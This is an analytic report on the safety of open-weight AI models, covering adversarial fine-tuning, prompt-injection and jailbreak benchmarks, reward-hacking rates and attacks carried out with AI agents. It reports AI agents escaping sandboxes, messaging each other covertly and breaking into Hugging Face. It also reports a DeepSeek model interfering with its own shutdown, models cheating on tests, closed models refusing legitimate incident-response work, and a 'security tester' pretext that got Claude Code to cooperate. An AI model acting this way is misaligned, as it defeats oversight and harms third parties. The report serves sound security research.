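Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and think that a collection of genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. A filter therefore has some value against people who have money but no expertise, though how much depends on the subject. Most viral protein sequences are already public, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the most sensitive data. Their models learned little about one family of viruses from data on other families, which suggests that such controls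 could work.

### Building the most dangerous version first

Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to find out, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, what attackers could turn it into. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss-120b but could train it further. They then took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods.

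For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with errors planted in them. It improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, its score rose from zero to above that of human experts, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser.

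To improve the model's hacking ability, the researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden code. The training hardly helped, and the improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. The model also failed every attempt at a longer exercise in a simulated network unless it got hints. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably give away an intruder in a live system.

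OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field. This seems fair, with some reservations. Wallace and colleagues admit that they had limited data and simple tools, and didn't try to put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their retrained model with other open-weight models that hadn't been retrained. This understates what an attacker could do with those models, and so probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

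The finding that specialised hacking training adds little to gpt-oss is no guide to what it would add to the agents of late 2026. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time poorly, misused its tools, and gave up on promising ideas too soon. Developers have since worked on these faults. MiniMax M3 kept improving a program for 24 hours, and Kimi K3's developers trained it specifically for long, difficult tasks.

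Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. They add that researchers still lack standard tests for this, and that changes other than fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. Compression is one such change, and people routinely compress large models to run them on desktop computers, so a tester who examined only the full-size version might miss a problem that many ordinary users have.

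### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Ten of the 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues list concern tampering, and a few of them are especially hard for agents. One is whether filtering can limit a harmful ability that overlaps heavily with a useful one. A coding agent doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen more contagious, so a developer can remove that knowledge and customers will hardly notice. But finding security flaws and fixing bugs both require an agent to read unfamiliar code, guess what unusual input would do to it, write a small program to check, and learn from the error message. A developer could remove articles about known attacks, but the agent would keep the skills to find new ones.

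The gpt-oss experiment supports this. If better hacking depended mainly on specialised knowledge, training on 264 security puzzles should have made more difference. The model's general skills as an agent held it back, so a developer who improves those skills for honest customers will probably improve its hacking too. There may also be no safeguard to remove, since the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, presumably because they resemble legitimate security work.

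Dangerous abilities may also emerge from harmless training data. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can piece together general knowledge from scattered hints. This seems almost certain for software, since public code is full of flaws and their fixes. No filter could remove all of these and still leave a model that programs well.

Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which a developer trains a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in one part of the weights. The developer can cut that part out before release and keep the complete model for trusted users. This would suit biology, where vetted researchers would keep a useful tool. It is much less likely to work for hacking, because the model may use the same weights to find software flaws and to write good code.

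O'Brien and colleagues argue that an agent which looks up filtered facts adds little danger, because a person could use the same search tool. This is true of a simple fact but less convincing for a long project, where an agent might read and combine hundreds of papers. On the other hand, human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows no virology might search badly and misjudge what it finds. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Someone could run one fairly cheaply by giving the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models, which are public, the same search tool and research tasks. However, models of that size may be too weak as agents to settle the question.

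Filtering also doesn't teach an agent safe habits, such as asking before it deletes files or ignoring instructions hidden in a web page. An agent can learn these only through training on how to behave, and harmless fine-tuning may weaken them as it does refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight agent to its own work should therefore repeat its safety tests on the adapted version.

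## Independent safety tests of released models

Several outside groups have tested open-weight models as their developers released them. The open models usually did worse than the best closed ones, most clearly at resisting prompt injection. But scores varied widely among both open and closed models, and a few closed models did as badly as any open one. Most of the tests also compared an open model running on its own with a closed model behind its developer's filters. This comparison is useful for choosing a model to run, but it can't show which developer trained its model better.

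Testers look for several kinds of failure. In hijacking, a prompt injection makes the agent carry out an attacker's instructions. A jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request so that a model answers it instead of refusing. Reward hacking, or cheating, means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the task.

### Hijacking

Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of test results, on 1 December. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often at least one of 15 different prompt injection attacks works. According to the news site iAfrica, the attacks compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*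 gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in general ability.

Other tests report how often a single attempt works, so it helps to convert these scores. If p is the chance that one attempt works, and the attempts are independent, the chance P that at least one of 15 works is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^15

Solving for p gives:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/15)

For Nemotron, P is 0.943, so p is 1 − 0.057^(1/15), or about 17%.

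| Model | Cases compromised within 15 attempts | Implied rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open) | 94.3% | 17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 2.3% | 0.16% |

Nemotron's score over 15 attempts is 41 times Gemini's, but its implied rate per attempt is more than 100 times Gemini's. The 15-attempt scores understate the difference because they can't go above 100%.

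The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, because some cases are easier to attack than others and similar attacks tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that 2.3% of Gemini's cases fail every time and the rest never do. Gemini would get the same score after 15 attempts, but its rate per attempt would be 2.3%, and more attempts wouldn't make any more cases fail. With independent attempts, about 79% of cases would fail within 1,000 tries. The score after 15 attempts doesn't show which of these very different risks an agent that reads thousands of emails would face.

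*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. About 3% of attempts succeeded.

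Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with about 60 successful attacks in some 12,000 attempts. Those successes occurred in only 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios, whereas 60 successes spread at random would have reached about 30. Some scenarios were probably much easier than others, though part of the clustering may be due to contestants choosing which scenarios to attack. Attacks also varied in quality. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude models, at least half worked again, although only about 1% of all attempts on those models had succeeded.

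On every model, successes still rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The risk to a busy agent therefore probably lies between the two extremes, and a score of 2.3% after 15 attempts does not guarantee safety against someone who tries thousands of times. But the contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

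CAISI's tests suggest that open-weight models have become more resistant to hijacking. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

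Ten months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI tried them with four attacker goals and hid the instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. It also built an automated attacker that adapted to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted this attacker for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed models. The adaptive test is more informative because a developer can train a model against public attacks. CAISI's advice on testing for hijacking also recommends adaptive attacks and several attempts per task.

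### Refusing harmful requests

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit. They asked the model for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused every plain request, but three simple jailbreaks, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. The jailbroken model's answers were almost as competent as usual. The quickest jailbreak had been public since an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged, so DeepSeek could have caught it before release with a test that required very little effort.

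CAISI got a similar result the year before. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

Long conversations are another weak point. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for the networking company Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then held conversations of typically 5 to 10 turns in which an AI attacker adapted to the model's replies. The attacker pursued 96 harmful aims, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation. A conversation counted as a failure if the attacker achieved its aim.

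| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6% | 40% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu, now Z.ai) | 7% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 13% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 17% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 93% |

The exact ranking isn't very reliable. Chang and colleagues held 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 each if they divided them evenly, so a score near 50% could be off by 12 points in either direction. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model, both to attack the models and to grade their answers. Gemma's low score may partly reflect its size, since a model with only a billion parameters might fail to follow a long conversation or give an answer too poor to count as harmful. But the difference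 between gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Large 2 is much too large to be noise.

Artificial Analysis' Safety Index penalises needless refusals, which FAR.AI's and Cisco's tests do not. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with refusals of harmful requests counting for more. The index combines five evaluations and covers 56 models. One of the evaluations builds on *Fortress*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *Fortress* has more than 1,000 adversarial prompts written by experts, each paired with a harmless counterpart, and a panel of AI models grades the answers.

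The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It measures how a model answers requests and leaves malicious tool calls for a later version, so a high score doesn't show that the model would behave well as an agent with access to a company's files.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in 10 agent tasks where it had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, with up to 300 messages per task. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones.

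CAISI (2026) and the UK's AISI tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from writing exploits or attacking a simulated network. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed the 32-step network attack that AISI had earlier used to test GLM-5.2. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows that K3 could attack a small, poorly protected business if somebody gave it a way in.

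It is hard to say what these models should have done. Security teams write exploits to find out which flaws are serious, so a model that refused all such work would be much less useful to them. A hosting company can make exceptions for trusted defenders, but the developer of a downloadable model has to choose one behaviour for everyone.

Encouragingly, the two institutes published their findings on K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their assessment was only preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run.

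### Cheating

Gray Swan's results on cheating are less favourable to closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

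Google thus made both the models that best resisted prompt injection and a different model that cheated most, which is a good reason to distrust any single safety ranking. A company that wants an agent to read customers' emails should care most about prompt injection, while one that wants an agent to fix its software should also worry about faked test results.

Cheating may also be the fairest basis for comparing how developers train their models. Providers' filters mainly detect dangerous content, and an agent that rigs a test of its own code produces none. Filters therefore probably explain little of the difference in cheating between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed models.

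Agents sometimes cheat by escaping the test environment. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that the startup Frontier Security saw K3 escape a sandbox built by AISI, much as closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their sandboxes.

### What a provider's filters add

When CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, it ran the open-weight models on its own servers without filters. It tested the American closed models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on. Artificial Analysis does the same because it wants to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model, and such an attacker would be unlikely to install a filter. An open-weight model should do better than these scores suggest if a company adds filters before offering it to customers.

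Few published tests isolate the effect of filters. Concordia AI reportedly found that a DeepSeek model interfered with its own shutdown in 40% of trials without a provider's filters and 12% with them. If that result is accurate, the filters reduced interference by about 70%. They might be more or less effective against jailbreaks, which are closer to what most filters are built to catch.

Filters would have had to block more than nine in ten harmful answers to explain one of the largest gaps, between response rates of 94% and 8% in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test. The American models tested also included the open-weight gpt-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied with public jailbreaks 5% to 12% of the time. If gpt-oss was in that range without filters, then training must account for much of the difference.

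Hosting a model doesn't guarantee protection either. Struppek and colleagues ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's own service, so any filters DeepSeek had there failed to stop them.

CAISI could probably have separated the effects of filters from those of training. It used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters disabled to measure the models' full capabilities. If it had also run the refusal and hijacking tests on those versions, it could have compared all four models without filters. Anyone can also add a filter to GLM-5.2 and repeat the tests, because its weights are public.

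### Are open-weight models less safe?

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, who calls the safeguards in open-weight models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. That is fair for refusals when the user is the attacker, but it doesn't apply to hijacking, where an outsider attacks an agent whose user wants the protection to work. A company that runs its own copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro has no reason to weaken the model's resistance to prompt injection and would benefit from strengthening it.

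The scores of unmodified open and closed models overlap. The table adds results from FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, which counted "universal" jailbreaks, those that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the group tried 1,500 attacks on each of four closed models. All the figures measure failures, so lower is better.

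| Test | Best closed model | Weak closed model | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking within 15 attacks (Gray Swan) | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
| Hijacking, all contest attempts (Dziemian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% | Kimi K2, 4.8% |
| Hijacking, replay of successful attacks (Dziemian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% | Amazon Nova 1 Premier, 51% | Kimi K2 Thinking, 30%; Qwen3 VL 235B, 53% |
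| Cheating (Gray Swan) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | Several among the worst |
| Universal jailbreaks found (FAR.AI) | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 0 | Grok 4.5, 448 | Not tested |

The best closed model does better than every open one listed, usually by a wide margin. But closed models vary widely, so choosing one doesn't in itself give a customer much assurance of safety. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while more than $14,200 of searching found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

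A developer's effort on safety seems to matter more than whether it releases the weights. Every model in Cisco's test was open, yet the share of conversations in which the attack succeeded ranged from 26% to 93%. Chang and colleagues link the differences to developers' priorities. Meta expected companies using Llama to add protections suited to their own products, and Mistral warned that its model had no moderation mechanisms. Developers can also improve quickly, as Google did with its closed models. In the replay of successful hijacking attacks, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

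Differences in capability explain less. Across all 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance to hijacking, which could easily be chance. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers hijacked Gemini nearly twice as often. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models did resist better, so comparing a small open model with a large closed one could mislead. But size doesn't predict much either, since the smallest model in Cisco's test did best in long conversations.

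Openness could still reduce safety indirectly. Developers have less reason to spend money on refusals if users can strip them out, and less money to spend if downloads earn them little. This might explain weak refusals, but it is a poor excuse for weak resistance to hijacking, which honest users need and won't remove. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, similarly says that companies hosting a model themselves want to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in".

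On the available evidence, open-weight models as released are mostly less safe than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not clearly less safe than closed models in general. Nothing in these tests suggests that publishing a model's weights makes the model easier to hijack through a document it reads. However, anyone with the weights can practise attacks on a private copy without the developer noticing, which may help them attack other people's agents built on the same model.

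### Who runs and funds the tests

Most of the testers have something to gain. Gray Swan, for example, sells security products, does private evaluations for AI laboratories and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It pays for its public tests itself, keeps control of the findings and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia's own model came last on prompt injection, which suggests that it didn't receive favourable treatment.

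AISI and several AI companies supported Gray Swan's earlier contest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and staff from some of these companies co-wrote the paper. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did well, which could raise concerns about bias, though one of Amazon's was among the easiest to hijack.

Nvidia also worked with Microsoft to write the classification of risks behind the Artificial Analysis index, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Both companies release open-weight models, and Nvidia is expected to buy Hugging Face, another of the index's partners. Companies with models in the ranking therefore helped decide which risks it covers, though this doesn't make the scores wrong.

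Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, and Chang and colleagues say their paper is partly meant to show the value of such products. They tested no closed models, so their results can't show that open models are worse.

CAISI has no product to sell, but it works for a government that is competing with China. Its 2025 announcement compared "American vs. adversary AI" and quoted the commerce secretary as calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. It grouped models by country, so gpt-oss appeared on the American side. The GLM-5.2 assessment is more balanced and details which filters were on, which version of the model CAISI ran and how CAISI chose the attacks.

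Similar public reports may not appear for a while. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre, recently renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could soften the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

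## Recorded attacks, accidents and defensive use

Hackers used open-weight models, most often DeepSeek's, in several documented campaigns in 2026. Attackers can download an open-weight model or use it through a hosting company, and most reports don't establish which they did. In the case with the fullest records, the attacker used DeepSeek's own hosted service. In the year's best-known accident, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, which then used an open-weight model to investigate.

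### The attacks in 14 countries

On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the targets included foreign ministries on several continents, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers.

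The group used ARTEX, an open-source harness for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The models divided each intrusion into tasks, chose the commands to run and tried another route when one failed. A person picked the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, this person also supplied login keys from an old leak.

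The techniques were familiar, so the models mainly added speed and breadth. In The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person hacking by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Vapor Panda hadn't been seen using AI tools for intrusions before, and its range of targets grew with this campaign.

How often the attacks worked is much less clear. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the hackers were active inside nine organisations. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from under 5% to about 70%. It is also unknown whether the group ran its own copy of the DeepSeek model or paid for a hosted one.

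The FBI analysed ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the bureau's explanation that these models are capable and fairly cheap, and have no observable guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

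### A lone attacker in Zhuhai

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to study one attacker in Zhuhai, China, in unusual detail because the attacker's agent had set up a file server in the wrong folder. This accidentally exposed the whole operation online, including its settings and session logs.

The agent ran on a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's hosted service. In a session in May, it looked for internet-facing software with a known flaw and downloaded public attack code. When that attack failed, it compared ten product families and chose a more promising one, which had 25,209 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them, checked about 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. None of its attacks worked, because the targets' settings happened to block them. Working by hand, the attacker stole data from three organisations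 and ran commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. That estimate seems high for a search that checked about 40 systems, but Unit 42's point that the attack only narrowly failed is fair, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable to it.

The attacker had also set up OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks controls like these probably pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek.

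### Open and closed models together

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found in August that hacking groups linked to the Chinese government had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes how three of these groups used the models. The table lists these three groups with the cases above. It also includes a campaign, reported by the security company Deepwatch, in which the attackers used an open and a closed model together.

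| Attacker | Model | What the model did | Hosted or downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and an unidentified model | Planned intrusions and chose commands | Not known |
| Lone attacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek | Chose targets and tried to break in | Hosted |
| Grimfengxi | DeepSeek | Wrote attack code | Not known |
| Teleboyi | DeepSeek | Collected internet addresses and mapped a company's domains | Not known |
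| Huapi | Probably DeepSeek | Helped attack a company's email system | Not known |
| Group reported by Deepwatch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Code | DeepSeek did the reasoning that Claude restricts; Claude Code ran commands and built phishing sites | DeepSeek not known; Claude hosted |

Hackers use closed models as well as open-weight ones. The attackers in Deepwatch's case got Claude Code to cooperate by telling it that it was working for an authorised security tester. TeamT5 also found a group using Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company's network, and another firm found a seller of hacking software using ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

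Hackers don't necessarily choose the strongest models. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 by August, and its researchers believe K3 costs too much for hackers to run.

### Reports that name no model

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined penetration-testing frameworks with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to models, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports. Some attacks disabled services or breached systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the frameworks mostly exploited simple weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems.

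The NCSC said that AI had made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It didn't name any models or separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so its statement can't add any cases to the table. In November, the security company Kaspersky described a campaign in which an agent helped Chinese-speaking attackers take over administrator accounts at educational institutions in Africa and Latin America within three to four days. Nobody has publicly identified the agent's model, so this campaign can't be added to the table either.

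AI hacking frameworks spread much as open weights do. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Because ARTEX works with models from many companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, finding it on a network doesn't reveal which model the attacker used.

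Researchers disagree about whether any attackers have fully automated an attack. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group says there is no evidence of this yet, while the security company Sysdig said in July that it had documented a ransomware attack carried out entirely by an agent. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that same month without human direction, but OpenAI had not intended them to attack a real company.

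### The Hugging Face intrusion

The incident began in May 2026, while OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes meant to keep them offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found they could leave each other messages on an internal service for installing software. By 26 May they were also using it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this at the time.

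According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents then overloaded the service, which went down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, although the managers in charge of incident response still had not realised that the agents were communicating.

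In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on those tasks rarely gave up. On 8 July the agents got online again and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

Two days later, an agent found 14 login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them with other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

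Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, roughly 160 an hour. Most of the actions failed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the investigators' finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the agents. It announced the incident on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and told the public on 21 July.

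The investigators wanted a language model to go through the records of the attack, which contained large amounts of real attack code. They first tried leading closed models, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

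The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers to reconstruct the sequence of events, decode most of the agents' encrypted material and list the credentials the agents had touched. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the breach too. Hugging Face says its alarm system uses a language model but doesn't say which one.

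After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. A developer can't do this to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and OpenAI expects open models to reach similar ability soon. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3's escape from its test sandbox was milder, because the model didn't try to enter other companies' websites.

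Simple mistakes by operators can cause similar accidents. In a lab test, the security company Xbow forgot to switch on its agent's guardrails, and the agent broke into a system and stole credentials, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. People who run downloaded models have to set up all external safeguards themselves, so they have more chances to make this kind of mistake.

### What refusals cost defenders

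In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), of Cisco's threat research group Talos, uses the Hugging Face case to argue that guardrails now hurt defenders more than attackers. The "safety penalty" is the time a security team loses when a hosted model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining how malware works. An analyst then has to do the work by hand, perhaps during an attack. Attackers can avoid the penalty by picking a model that rarely refuses.

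Bianco agrees that the penalty was worth accepting when closed models were far better than open ones, but thinks open-weight models have since mostly caught up in reasoning. Security teams should therefore record how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready. Bianco points out that Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting them is its business, while most organisations lack the expertise to do so.

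Bianco argues convincingly that a fallback is needed, but the size of the penalty is less well supported because Hugging Face hasn't said how much time it lost to the refusals. Bianco also calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained", although it refused some requests in CAISI's tests. It did comply with the agent tasks, which are closer to what the investigators needed.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defenders need the same abilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to give these to everyone (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue has a commercial interest in this view, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The company is more cautious in its own disclosure, where it states that the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

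Closed developers can meet much of the same need by vetting defenders and loosening restrictions for them. OpenAI (2026) said in its statement on the incident that it had added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and encouraged other defenders to apply. Anthropic has made Mythos Preview available to selected organisations for defensive work. Approved defenders may get a stronger model this way than any they could download, and the developer can still watch for misuse.

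Vetted access has to be in place before an attack, though, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only afterwards. An investigator would also have to send the provider data from the attack, which might contain live passwords. Access can disappear for reasons unrelated to the defender, as when the US government blocked distribution of two Anthropic models in June.

An open-weight fallback needs preparation too. GLM-5.2's weights alone would fill about six 80-gigabyte accelerators. A smaller company could use a third-party host, but it would lose the privacy that Hugging Face valued. It seems sensible for a large organisation to apply for vetted access and test a downloaded model in advance.

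### What would they have used instead?

Releasing these models' weights removes some of the developer's means of control, and Cybernews quotes Anthropic's Guillaume Princen as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". The marginal risk is hard to estimate, however, because it depends on what attackers would have used if they couldn't get the weights.

The published weights seem to have given the attacker in Zhuhai almost no advantage. The agent would have worked the same way if DeepSeek had kept the weights private and run the same hosted service. DeepSeek's weak guardrails mattered more than its release policy. But publishing the weights limits how much DeepSeek could achieve by tightening those guardrails later, because the attacker could move to another host or a private copy.

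Attackers can also get closed models illegally. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. The security company Bitsight found the tool while studying 16 criminal forums. Bitsight also found a reseller, CloseRouter, that offered both open and commercial models far below official prices.

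Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. The table shows what that many input tokens would cost from different sellers. It leaves out output tokens and any discount for repeated input.

| Source of the model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 from most hosts | $3.00 | $4,200 |
| GLM from its developer | $1.12 | $1,568 |
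| Open or commercial models from CloseRouter | about $0.10 | about $140 |
| GLM from CloseRouter | $0.053 | $74 |

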